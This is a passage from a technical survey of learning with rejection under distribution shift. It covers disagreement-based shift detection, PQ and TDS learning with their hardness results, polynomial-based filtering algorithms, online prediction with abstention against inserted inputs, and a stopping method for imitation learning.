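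|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

The advantage is greatest for the tissue slides, where ten inputs were nearly always enough to detect the shift. On the other two data sets, ten inputs were enough less than half the time.

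When ten disagreeing classifiers were trained on the CIFAR photographs, the existing classifier's accuracy on the inputs where no new classifier disagreed with it rose with each one added. The existing classifier was therefore more likely to be wrong on the inputs that Rejectron's method would reject first. This is better evidence for the principle than the letter experiment, because the search used disagreement and the shift was subtle.

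The amount of training has to be chosen carefully. With 100 test inputs, ten batches of training were enough to tell shifted from unshifted samples almost perfectly. After much longer training, the new classifiers disagreed on every input in both samples, so their disagreements no longer distinguished the two.

Detectron also lacks a guarantee like Rejectron's. Ginsberg and colleagues proved that a high enough rate of disagreement on unseen test inputs implies a shift, but the proof requires setting some test inputs aside. With only ten test inputs available, they preferred to train and measure on the same ones and rely on the calibration runs. An alarm does not prove that the classifier has become less accurate. All three shifts in the table were known to reduce accuracy, so the figures do not measure how often Detectron would raise an alarm for a harmless shift.

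### Later disagreement methods

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proved that with more than two classes, Detectron's training objective can miss disagreement that a better search would find. Suppose there are five classes, and one kind of input has a weight of 1 in the test data and 0.5 in the training data, so disagreeing on it gains more than it loses. But Detectron's objective divides the weight of 1 equally among the four other classes, so each gets 0.25 while the original label keeps 0.5. The trained model therefore still predicts the original label, and Detectron misses the disagreement.

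The paper's alternative objective only lowers the probability of the original label, without constraining the other classes. On heart-disease data with five severity levels and ten test inputs, it raised the AUC (the probability that a shifted sample looks more suspicious than an unshifted one) from 0.821 to 0.908. With 50 inputs both objectives were nearly perfect, and with two classes they are equivalent. In tests on image data where an attacker had altered half of the target inputs, the new objective found the most disagreement of three objectives in every case. This matters for Rejectron because if the search misses the strongest rival, the algorithm stops too early and its error bound no longer holds.

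Detectron needs the training data and further training every time it checks a new batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses both drawbacks with a method called D3M, which trains a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible classifiers. To check a batch, D3M samples many sets of predictions from this layer and records the largest disagreement with the average prediction. It raises an alarm if this disagreement exceeds nearly all the values it recorded earlier on data from P.

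D3M samples rivals instead of searching for the strongest one as Rejectron does, so it needs less computation but is less sensitive. It detected the shift less often than the disagreement version of Detectron in six of nine comparisons, even though D3M allowed 10% false alarms and Detectron, whose figures match those from 2022, allowed only 5%. D3M's results also varied widely. With 20 heart-disease records, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across ten runs.

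D3M's main advantage is that it is designed to ignore harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The model remained about as accurate on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included other ages, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

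*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron to detect harmful shifts because it needs little tuning and works well with fewer than 100 test inputs. Goel and colleagues instead analyse a version of Rejectron that runs at each step of a task, and a later section covers their work.

### Judging each input by itself

A system that must answer immediately can't wait for a batch. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case, SPADE, which doesn't use the test set. SPADE works with the network's internal representation of an input, a list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. For each class, it measures how far training inputs lie from their neighbours in the same class. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large values, to fit a curve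 to the largest of these distances. SPADE abstains when a new input is unusually far from the training examples of its predicted class.

SPADE has its own guarantee against small changes to training inputs. If an attacker alters a training input so that the network assigns it to the wrong class, then with probability at least 1 − τ, where τ is a chosen failure rate, either SPADE abstains or the alteration is larger than a certain size. This size is 1/K times the difference between the distance separating the two classes and the distance typical of extreme cases within a class. The constant K limits how strongly a change to the input can affect the internal representation. K can be large for a deep network, in which case the guarantee covers only tiny changes. The guarantee does not cover a capital letter or a scan of a new disease, because these are not small alterations of training inputs.

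A per-input method can have to reject many ordinary inputs to catch most unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SPADE had to reject 85% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the images in the most difficult unfamiliar set. For pictures of textures, which look very different from ordinary photographs, it had to reject 25%. A simpler rule based directly on the distance to the nearest neighbours did slightly better in both cases, at 84% and 23%. For slightly altered CIFAR-10 images, both methods had to reject about 54% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the altered ones. In PQ-learning, these percentages would count as rejections on P, which must be small.

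SPADE and URejectron fail in different situations. SPADE can reject the first unfamiliar scan, whereas URejectron needs enough similar scans to exceed its tolerance. But if a misclassified letter is a normal distance from the training examples of its predicted class, its 3,000 near-copies are too, and SPADE accepts them all.

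## Running time and what can replace exact error minimization

Rejectron makes few calls to its ERM oracle and does little else, so its running time is essentially the oracle's. As Klivans and colleagues noted in 2026, ERM is NP-hard even for very simple classes. No known method solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on every data set, and most researchers expect that none exists.

Conjunctions illustrate the difficulty. A conjunction labels a string of bits 1 exactly when certain bits are all 1. If some conjunction fits all the labels, the learner can find one by keeping every bit that is 1 in all the positive examples. If none fits, the learner has to choose which examples to get wrong, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially. Rejectron often creates data that no classifier fits, because it reverses h's labels on the test inputs. Assuming a simple P does not help, because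 the test inputs come from an arbitrary Q.

The hardness of ERM does not settle how hard PQ-learning is, because another algorithm might avoid ERM. Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ-learning is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as learning with one-sided error. In that problem, the labels may be arbitrarily noisy, and the learner must find a classifier that almost never labels a negative example positive and misses hardly more positives than the best classifier in C with no false positives. This places PQ-learning between ordinary and agnostic learning in difficulty. Parity functions are PQ-learnable in polynomial time, although no efficient agnostic learner for them is known, and several cryptographic systems rely on there being none. Conjunctions are easy in ordinary learning, but an efficient PQ-learner for them would give an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which combine several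 conjunctions with "or" (for example, "fever and cough, or rash and headache"). In a formula with s conjunctions, none has false positives, and at least one catches at least 1/s of the positives. A one-sided learner could therefore do slightly better than guessing, and boosting, which combines many weak rules, would make the result accurate. Whether DNF formulas are efficiently learnable, a question open since 1984, was still unknown in May 2026.

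### Assuming a well-behaved training distribution

These hardness results apply to learners that must succeed for every P. Later work assumes that P is a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, but still allows any Q. In 2024, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gave the first efficient PQ-learners of this type for several basic classes. Before then, every known PQ-learner for general halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs took time exponential in some power of v, the number of variables.

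Halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin are the easiest case. Gaussian inputs point in all directions, so the learner can estimate the boundary closely from their labels. It rejects only inputs that are near this estimate and on which two plausible halfspaces disagree. This takes polynomial time and requires no test inputs.

A general halfspace can have its boundary so far from the origin that all the training inputs get the same label. The labels then give almost no information about the boundary's direction, and most of Q's probability may lie beyond the boundary. The learner therefore rejects test inputs that lie unusually far out in some direction for a Gaussian. Without label noise, this takes time v^O(log 1/ε).

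### Sandwiching polynomials

For richer classes, the 2024 algorithm replaces the search through C with a search through polynomials. It relies on a pair of polynomials that enclose the true rule f from below and above:

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x.

These are *sandwiching polynomials* if the gap p_up − p_down is also small on average under P. The inequalities hold even on inputs that P almost never produces. This is essential because Q may concentrate on those inputs, where an ordinary approximation that is accurate on average under P could be badly wrong.

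Suppose f is the conjunction of 100 bits, which as a polynomial is their product and has degree 100. A much simpler pair is p_down = 0 and p_up = the product of the first seven bits. If the bits are uniformly random, the average gap is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%, so degree 7 is enough for that accuracy.

The degree matters because a polynomial of degree ℓ in v variables has up to (v+1)^ℓ coefficients, and the learner has to search over all of them. With 100 bits and degree 7, there are about 17 billion coefficients, far fewer than the 2^100 possible inputs.

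The 2024 algorithm requires the average *squared* gap to be small, a condition known as L2 sandwiching. This was convenient because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so an algorithm that controls the averages of polynomials also controls squared errors. The same is not true of absolute differences, as Klivans and colleagues explained in 2023.

The average squared gap can be much larger than the average gap. If the gap is 100 on one input in 10,000 and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.01 while its average square is 1. For DNF formulas, the best known degree for L2 sandwiching is exponentially higher than for L1 sandwiching, which limits only the average gap.

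### Iterative Chow Filtering

Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed in May 2026 that L1 sandwiching is enough for PQ-learning. Their algorithm first fits a polynomial to the training labels, minimizing the average absolute error, and then applies a threshold to the polynomial to get h. The fitting step is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently, and the training error of h comes close to the best in C even when labels are noisy.

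To find the acceptance set S, the algorithm uses a procedure called Iterative Chow Filtering. The name refers to Chow parameters, which are the averages of a classifier's output multiplied by simple products of the variables. The procedure has a parameter R, normally 1/ρ, where ρ is the permitted rejection rate on P. It works as follows:

1. Reject any input on which some permitted low-degree polynomial takes an extreme value. P rarely produces such inputs.
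2. Consider the low-degree polynomials p for which the average of h·|p| over the training inputs is small. Find the one with the largest average of h·p over the test sample, counting only accepted inputs. Do the same with 1 − h in place of h, and keep whichever result is larger.
3. If this largest average is small, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a threshold τ such that the region where h·|p| (or (1 − h)·|p|) exceeds τ contains more than R times as large a share of the test sample as of the training sample. Reject the whole region and return to step 2.

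Suppose f is the conjunction of the first 20 of 100 bits and P is uniform. Only about one training input in a million is positive, so a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain only negative examples, and h may answer 0 everywhere. Suppose also that half of the inputs from Q have all of the first 20 bits set to 1, and the other half look like P. Without abstaining, h would be wrong on half of Q.

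The product of the first seven bits equals 1 on 0.8% of P but on just over 50% of Q, about 64 times as often. With ρ = 0.05, R is 20, so the learner can reject every input whose first seven bits are all 1. This removes all the errors while rejecting only 0.8% of P. The search does not require knowing which bits are in f, and it may find a different polynomial that also works.

A suitable threshold always exists in step 4, because the average of a non-negative quantity is determined by how often it exceeds each threshold. If there were no threshold that the quantity exceeded much more often on the test sample than on the training sample, its average on the test sample could not be so large.

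Each round removes at least R times as large a share of the test sample as of the training sample. All the rounds together therefore reject at most 1/R = ρ of the training inputs, by the same argument as for Rejectron with a small weight Λ. The same bound holds for P, up to sampling error. Each round also removes at least a fixed share of the test sample, so the number of rounds does not grow with the sample size.

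Unlike Rejectron's search for a rival, which can be NP-hard, the search over polynomials in step 2 is a convex problem.

### From polynomials to errors

When the loop stops, accepted inputs satisfy the following condition for the relevant polynomials, up to small error terms:

average of h·p over accepted inputs from Q ≤ R · (average of h·p over P).

Inputs rejected from Q count as 0 in the average on the left. The same inequality holds with 1 − h in place of h.

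To bound the errors where h answers 1 and f is 0, take p = 1 − p_down. This polynomial is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever f is 0. Hence

rate of these errors on Q ≤ average of h·(1 − p_down) over accepted inputs from Q
≤ R · (average of h·(1 − p_down) over P)
≤ R · (rate of these errors on P + average gap).

The same argument works with p_up for errors where h outputs 0 and f is 1. The learner does not need f or its sandwiching polynomials as input, because it searches over all polynomials of the required degree and size.

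### Why the comparison has to be multiplicative

An earlier method for TDS learning, where the learner may reject the whole test distribution, required the Chow parameters to be almost equal on P and Q. A PQ-learner cannot always make them almost equal by rejecting inputs. In the earlier example, P is uniform from −1 to 1, Q is uniform from 0 to 1, and the learner must accept nearly all of Q. If h outputs 1 on non-negative numbers, its average is 1/2 on P but stays close to 1 on Q after filtering.

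The multiplicative condition causes no difficulty here because Q is at most twice as dense as P everywhere, so the average of any non-negative quantity is at most twice as large under Q as under P. With R = 20, the algorithm rejects nothing beyond what the preliminary step removes. This is the right outcome because an h with low error on P has at most twice that error on Q.

### Running times

The table compares the new running times with the best earlier PQ-learners, for a fixed error and rejection rate and no label noise.

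| Class | Training distribution | Iterative Chow Filtering | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform bits | v^O(log² s) | v^Õ(√s) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform bits | v^((log s)^O(t)) | v^(√s·(log s)^O(t)), formulas only |
| Sign of a quadratic polynomial | Uniform bits | Polynomial in v | 2^O(v) |
| Sign of a polynomial of constant degree | Gaussian | Polynomial in v | 2^poly(v) |
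| Any function of a constant number of halfspaces | Isotropic log-concave | Polynomial in v | None |

The log-concave distributions in the last row include Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes. The 2024 method did not cover this case because it also needs a bound on the size of the polynomials' coefficients, which no one had proved.

For DNF formulas, the new running time is *quasipolynomial*, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. This essentially matches the known running time for ordinary learning from uniform bits, so allowing Q to be arbitrary adds little to it.

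A running time that is polynomial in v can still be impossibly long. For a single halfspace with Gaussian inputs, the required degree is of order 1/(ερ)², ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = ρ = 0.1, the degree is 10,000, so the running time is roughly v^10,000. The specialised 2024 method for noise-free halfspaces is far faster, with an exponent of order log(1/ε). For DNF formulas, the degree grows only with log(1/(ερ)), so higher accuracy increases the running time much less.

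The method avoids the oracle but needs an assumption about P and a larger sample. Its proof requires a number of training and test inputs polynomial in (v+1)^ℓ, whereas Rejectron's sample size depends on the VC dimension, which is only v + 1 for halfspaces.

That assumption has two parts. P must be *hypercontractive*, which limits how often a low-degree polynomial can take values far above its average, and the class C must have low-degree sandwiching polynomials under P. All log-concave distributions and all distributions of independent bits are hypercontractive. Photographs and medical scans are not Gaussian, and no one has shown that useful image classifiers satisfy the second condition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ-learning requires sandwiching polynomials.

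### The guarantee for noisy labels

Iterative Chow Filtering also has the sharpest known error bound for imperfect model classes. Let f be the classifier in C that achieves λ, the smallest sum of training and test error, and call its two errors λ_train and λ_test. With a rejection rate of at most ρ on P, the guarantee is

err_Q ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + best training error in C)/ρ + ε.

The bound divides only the training errors by ρ. If λ_train = 0.001, λ_test = 0.02, the best training error is 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 0.02 + 0.002/0.05 = 0.06, plus ε. Dividing λ_test by ρ as well would raise the 0.06 to 0.44. The 2024 algorithm's guarantee is of order λ/ρ, with an unspecified constant, so it does not separate training error from test error.

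The formula follows from the argument about polynomials. On accepted inputs from Q, h disagrees with f at most R = 1/ρ times as often as on P, up to small terms. On P, h and f disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their training errors. Adding λ_test accounts for the test labels that f gets wrong.

The choice of ρ determines the balance between errors and rejections. The best training error is at most λ_train, so

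rej_P + err_Q ≤ ρ + 2λ_train/ρ + λ_test + ε.

The sum of the first two terms is smallest when ρ = √(2λ_train), where it equals 2√(2λ_train). For λ_train = 0.02, ρ is 0.2 and the sum is 0.4, to which the bound adds λ_test and ε. The earlier lower bound, √(η/8), is 0.05 when η = 0.02. The sum and the lower bound both grow as the square root of the training error and differ only by a constant factor of 8.

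The gap is smaller for the construction behind the lower bound, because the all-zero function fits the training data perfectly there. The best training error is therefore 0, and the first two terms become ρ + λ_train/ρ. With λ_train = 0.02, their smallest total is 0.28, twice the unavoidable 0.14 in the example with seven rare inputs. But as with η in Rejectron, the user has to know λ_train to choose the best ρ.

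### Accepting or rejecting the whole test distribution

Klivans and colleagues introduced TDS learning in 2023 in search of efficient algorithms. Its requirements are weaker than those of PQ-learning. If the learner accepts the test distribution Q, it must return a classifier with error at most ε on Q, and it must accept with high probability when P = Q.

Their main method compares the *moments* (averages of products of variables) of the test sample with those of P. The learner rejects if any low-degree moment differs noticeably. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with its sign. This method can reject a test distribution that is very close to P in total variation distance, even if the change is harmless.

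A PQ-learner yields a TDS learner with little extra work. The TDS learner runs the PQ-learner and accepts the test distribution if S rejects only a small share of the test sample. When P = Q, that share is small because rej_P is small. When the TDS learner accepts, the total error on Q is at most err_Q plus the rejection rate on Q.

This also gives a *tolerant* TDS learner, one that accepts whenever the total variation distance is at most some θ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain a better bound by analysing their filter directly:

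error on Q ≤ λ_test + R·(λ_train + best training error) + θ·R/(R − 1) + ε.

In a noise-free problem with θ = 0.01 and R = 11, the error is at most 1.1% plus ε. When labels are noisy, a lower R is better because R multiplies the training errors.

Some classes remain intractable even on uniform bits. In the 2023 paper, Klivans and colleagues considered monotone functions, for which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. For a fixed error, ordinary learners can learn them in time 2^Õ(√v), but every TDS learner needs time 2^Ω(v). Since a PQ-learner can be converted into a TDS learner, PQ-learning is at least as hard here.

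### Turning a rejection into a PQ-learner

Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 that TDS learning and PQ-learning are equivalent up to polynomial factors when P can be any distribution. Their reduction turns any efficient TDS learner that works for every P into an efficient PQ-learner. Before this, it had seemed possible that TDS learning was much easier, because it gives a verdict on the whole distribution without identifying suspicious inputs.

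If the TDS learner accepts Q, the reduction uses its classifier and answers every input. If the learner often rejects, it must detect some difference between m inputs from P and m inputs from Q, where m is the number of test inputs it uses. The reduction turns the learner's m-input test into a test for a single input.

The TDS learner usually accepts a set of m inputs from P. With a suitable training sample, replacing these inputs one at a time with inputs from Q lowers the probability of acceptance by at least 0.003 in total, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.003/m or more. A distinguisher can keep the other m − 1 inputs fixed at that step, put a new input in the remaining position and run the TDS learner, which accepts slightly more often if the new input comes from P. With m = 1,000, the difference may be only three in a million, so this distinguisher is very weak.

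The usual boosting methods for strengthening a weak distinguisher do not work here. They reweight the inputs and then need a new distinguisher on the reweighted data. The TDS learner might instead accept the reweighted test distribution and return a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted data but perhaps not on Q. Boosting could not then continue, because it would have no new distinguisher.

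The reduction instead sends inputs through a *branching program*, a network of decision points arranged in levels. At each point, it runs the TDS learner on the inputs from P and Q that reach it. If the TDS learner often rejects, the reduction builds a new weak distinguisher and uses it to send each input left or right to the next level. A path ends early where the TDS learner accepts, or where inputs from P or from Q rarely arrive. These end points correspond to the regions described earlier, alongside the ideal acceptance set. The PQ-learner uses the TDS learner's classifier where the TDS learner accepts, rejects where P is rare, and gives an arbitrary answer where Q is rare.

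An input moves through the network like a random walk with a slight bias towards one side if it comes from P and the other if it comes from Q. After T steps, the bias has moved it by about T/m, while chance has spread the inputs by about √T. The bias dominates once T exceeds m², and the proof uses on the order of m²·log(1/ε) levels. By then most inputs from P have separated from those from Q, so the PQ-learner can answer on the P side and reject on the Q side.

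The network would be extremely slow in practice. For m = 1,000, it could have more than a million levels, and judging one new input can require running the TDS learner at every decision point on its path. The reduction is valuable because it transfers hardness results from PQ-learning to TDS learning.

If P is arbitrary, TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for learning intersections of even two halfspaces. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of polynomially many halfspaces takes close to exponential time.

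Requiring a margin, meaning that no input lies very close to the boundary, does not remove the difficulty. Conjunctions are halfspaces with a reasonable margin on bit strings. An efficient TDS learner for them would give an efficient PQ-learner, and hence an efficient learner for DNF formulas. The reduction preserves the margin because it only restricts P to parts of its range. Unless these long-standing problems turn out to be easy, an efficient TDS learner for halfspaces needs a stronger assumption about P or some other help.

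The reduction also works with noisy labels. A TDS learner with error of order λ gives a PQ-learner with error of order λ/ρ at a rejection rate of order ρ, which is the best possible dependence. The reduction does not settle whether TDS learning and PQ-learning are equivalent for a fixed P, because the branching program has to run the TDS learner on restricted versions of P that may no longer be Gaussian or uniform. Klivans and colleagues cited constant-depth circuits with uniform training inputs as a case where only TDS learning had an efficient algorithm. Iterative Chow Filtering has since given an efficient PQ-learning algorithm for this case.

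### Asking for labels before the test

The hardness results assume that the learner receives labels only for random inputs from P. Klivans and colleagues also studied a learner that can ask for the label of any input, but only before it sees the test data. This learner can PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time without any assumption about P or Q.

A halfspace with unknown direction w labels x positive when w·x > 0 and negative otherwise. The learner draws random Gaussian points, asks for their labels, negates the points labeled negative, and averages all of them. The resulting vector has approximately the same direction as w. If this estimate is close enough, the labels of all inputs far from the estimated boundary are certain. The learner labels those inputs and rejects the rest.

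This would reject too much if most inputs from P lay close to the boundary. The learner therefore first applies a *Forster transform*, a linear change of coordinates that, after rescaling to unit length, spreads the training inputs evenly over all directions. If too many inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, it works within that subspace. In each round, the learner can then answer at least a fraction 1/(4v) of the remaining training inputs, which it sets aside before repeating the process on the rest. After at most 4v·ln(2/ε) rounds, no more than ε/2 of the training sample is left. With ten variables and ε = 0.1, that is about 120 rounds.

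With high probability, the resulting classifier makes no errors on the inputs it accepts, and it never uses the test sample. This meets Rivest and Sloan's strict standard of reliability. Earlier work found that such learners need exponentially many queries, but it allowed queries only within a bounded region, whereas here the learner may query points anywhere.

The queries may be difficult to answer in practice. With ten variables and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about ten million queries per round. The queried points are also artificial. A radiologist can label a real scan but may not be able to label a random combination of pixel values. The method is more likely to be practical when a simulation or laboratory measurement can supply the correct label for any input the learner constructs.

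## Inputs that arrive one at a time or in trajectories

A PQ-learner needs a batch of test inputs before it chooses S, but a content filter or a self-driving car often has to respond to each input as it arrives. In online learning models, the learner doesn't see the test inputs in advance, but it receives the correct label after each decision.

### Why intervals are impossible against a full adversary

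The strictest online model is Li and colleagues' "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework. As *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes it, the learner must never give a wrong answer and tries to abstain as rarely as possible. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum relaxed this by allowing a fixed number k of mistakes. In both models, an adversary may choose every input, and every abstention counts against the learner. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even intervals cannot be learned under these rules.

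A halving argument shows why, using only the intervals [a, 1], where a is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The adversary's first input is 0.5. If the learner answers, the adversary declares the answer wrong, and if the learner abstains, the adversary picks either label. The label shows whether a lies above or below 0.5, and the next input is the midpoint of the remaining range. Some interval always fits all the labels so far, yet the learner makes a mistake or abstains in every round. After a million rounds, a learner that has made at most k mistakes has abstained at least a million minus k times. Randomizing doesn't help the learner, because the adversary can pick a at random beforehand, and every answer is then wrong with probability 1/2.

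A PQ-learner could afford to reject all these inputs, because its limit on rejections applies only to P.

### Honest inputs mixed with inserted ones

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* brings this idea into online learning. Honest inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution P, and an adversary may insert any number of others. Each of the T rounds has three steps:

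1. The adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets through a fresh draw from P, which it has not yet seen.
2. The learner sees the input and answers or abstains.
3. The learner receives the correct label, even if it abstained, but never finds out whether the input was honest.

Every mistake counts, and so does every abstention on an input that was not inserted. One classifier f in C labels all inputs correctly, including the inserted ones.

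A PQ-learner starts with labelled examples that it knows came from P, whereas the online learner's past examples are a mixture it cannot separate. But the online learner sees the correct label after every round, and a PQ-learner never sees any test labels. A filter that misclassifies a spammer's image can therefore avoid repeating the mistake on the next 3,000 copies.

This requires a source that supplies labels promptly, which a platform with private messages may not have. Speculative execution, an example from *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), fits better. A computer guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early, or abstains and waits. Either way, evaluating the branch condition then reveals the right answer.

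The halving adversary is harmless in this model. For the intervals [a, 1], the learner can abstain whenever the label is uncertain, so it never makes a mistake. Among n honest inputs, only the nearest one on each side of a can have an uncertain label given the labels of the others. The n-th honest input therefore causes an abstention with probability at most 2/n, and inserted inputs can only narrow the uncertain range. Over a million honest inputs, this adds up to about 28 abstentions on average.

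For intervals with two unknown endpoints, a learner that abstains whenever the label is uncertain fails, as it did in the batch setting. The learner can instead answer "negative" until it makes a mistake, which reveals a positive point. After that, only the positions of the two endpoints are uncertain, and the learner can abstain near them.

### The algorithm when the learner knows P

The 2023 paper extends this approach to every class of finite VC dimension, provided the learner knows P. Let V be the version space, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that classifiers in V can label k random inputs from P in every possible way. The algorithm starts with k = d and computes the value ρ_k would take under each possible label for the new input. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger value, so a mistake reduces ρ_k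 by at least 40%.

Honest inputs rarely cause an abstention. If ρ_k stays large under both labels of x, there are many sets of k inputs that V can label in every way whichever label x has. Adding x to any of them gives a set of k + 1 inputs that V can label in every way, and the algorithm has already made sets of that size rare. Once ρ_k falls to T^(−k), the algorithm moves on to k − 1. In total, it makes about d²·log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d honest inputs on average.

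Blanchard and colleagues removed a factor of d from both bounds in November 2026 by combining all the levels into one measure:

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ_1(V) + β²·ρ_2(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V).

Their learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of Θ. Each mistake therefore reduces Θ to at most three quarters of its value. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and cannot fall below 1 while f remains in V,

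number of mistakes ≤ d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

On average, the learner abstains on at most 2T/β honest inputs. With d = 10, a million inputs and β = T, it makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two honest inputs on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts. The 2023 formulas give about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions on honest inputs.

The single-point class shows how this works. At the start Θ is 1 + β, because any one input can have either label but no two can both be positive. If a new input had the label 1, only one classifier would remain and Θ would fall to 1. The label 0 leaves Θ almost unchanged, so the learner answers 0. If the true label is 1, the learner has identified f. It therefore makes at most one mistake and never abstains, even though no PQ-learner can succeed on this class without test inputs.

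### When the learner does not know P

Without P, the learner cannot calculate ρ_k. It cannot safely estimate ρ_k from past inputs either, because the adversary can distort the estimate by inserting many copies of one input. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, for some class of VC dimension 1, every learner that does not know P has a combined number of mistakes and abstentions on honest inputs of at least order √T on average.

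The proof uses a tree in which, for T = 1,000,000, each node has 1,000 children. The true classifier assigns 1 to the nodes on one path from the root and 0 to all others. The inputs come in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block is drawn at random from the children of the next node on the path, exactly one of which is labeled 1. One block, chosen at random, is honest, and the adversary inserts the rest.

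The learner cannot tell which block is honest, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. Answering 0 on a new node has about the same chance of being wrong until the positive child appears. Either choice adds about 0.001 expected mistakes or counted abstentions per new node, for a total of order 1,000. A learner given P could identify the honest block and abstain in the others, where abstentions don't count.

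Four papers give upper bounds for unknown P. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) was the first to cover every class of finite VC dimension. The table shows how their bounds on the sum of mistakes and honest abstentions grow with T, ignoring logarithms. An adaptive adversary can react to earlier rounds, while an oblivious one fixes its insertions in advance.

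| Source | Classes | Growth with T | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* | VC dimension 1; axis-aligned rectangles | √T | Adaptive |
| Edelman and Goel | Halfspaces in the plane | T^(2/3) | Adaptive |
| Yu and Blanchard | All of finite VC dimension | T^(3/4) | Oblivious |
| Blanchard and colleagues | All of finite VC dimension | √T | Oblivious |

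In the last result, the learner keeps a running total instead of estimating probabilities. For each set U of past inputs, it checks whether classifiers that fit all the other labels can still label U in every possible way, and if so, it adds β^|U| to the total. Copies of an input cannot dilute the total because it is a sum, not an average. Each new example raises the total by at most a factor of 1 + β, and each mistake cuts it to at most three quarters of its previous value, so the number of mistakes is at most of order βT. Giving older inputs more weight removes a logarithmic factor from the number of honest abstentions, which is then of order d/β.

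Setting β = √(d/T) balances the two at order √(dT), which matches the lower bound that Blanchard and colleagues proved for general d. For d = 10 and a million inputs, √(dT) is about 3,200, but the explicit bound on mistakes is about 21,500, or 2.2% of inputs.

Per input, this is a rate of √(d/T), the same form as in PQ-learning, but the cause is different. The lower bound for PQ-learning holds even if the learner knows P, whereas here knowing P reduces the total to order d·log T.

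The main gap concerns adaptive adversaries, such as a spammer who watches which messages get through. Blanchard and colleagues handle them for structured classes, including halfspaces in any number of dimensions. Yu and Blanchard had posed the general case as an open question. Both papers also cover learners that receive no label after abstaining, which is more realistic for many filters. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the model to randomly flipped labels and identifies obstacles when no classifier in C is perfect.

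### Why a learner that acts must decide when to stop

In imitation learning, unlike in the models so far, the learner's answers change which honest inputs come next. A car that steers slightly wrong may end up near the edge of the road, where the expert never drove. The demonstrations do not show how to recover from there, so further errors become more likely.

Goel and colleagues adapted PQ-learning to this problem in May 2026. The learner receives an expert's demonstrations, with states and actions from a training environment but only states from a test environment, which may respond differently to the same actions. The learner chooses a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state, and a rule for when to stop.

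Rejecting single states would not be enough, because the car would still have to take some action in a rejected state, and that action could lead somewhere that neither data set covers. The unlabelled trajectories show only where the expert goes, so they don't help once the learner has left the expert's path. But if both policies are deterministic, the learner behaves exactly like the expert until their actions first differ, so it is safe if it stops by then.

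The learner may stop early in at most a fraction ε of runs in the training environment. In the test environment, its expected cost before stopping may exceed the expert's by at most ε.

An obvious method is to run Rejectron separately at each of the H steps. But the error allowances add up over the trajectory, so each step's tolerance must be 1/H of the total. The number of trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the per-step tolerance, so a 100-step task could need 10,000 times as many as a single decision with the same maximum cost.

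### How SeqRejectron chooses its validators

SeqRejectron avoids this problem by evaluating whole trajectories. It picks a base policy that fits all the demonstrations and a small set of other policies, called *validators*, that also fit them. The learner follows the base policy while every validator agrees with it, and stops at the first disagreement.

The validators should stop the learner no later than its first departure from the expert. The learner does not know which policy is the expert's, so the validators have to meet this requirement for every policy that fits the demonstrations.

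The proof that a small set is enough treats the choice of validators as a game. A challenger draws a policy at random from some distribution, and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. These K + 1 policies are interchangeable, so on any test trajectory the challenger's policy disagrees before every validator does with probability at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. The minimax theorem then implies that one random way of choosing K validators achieves this bound, on average over the test sample, against every possible challenger. K does not depend on the length of the task or the number of policies.

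To find this random choice, the algorithm plays the game repeatedly. Each round, it gives more weight to policies that earlier validator sets missed, then draws a new set using those weights. At the end it picks several of the sets at random and combines them, so an unlucky draw is less likely to make it fail.

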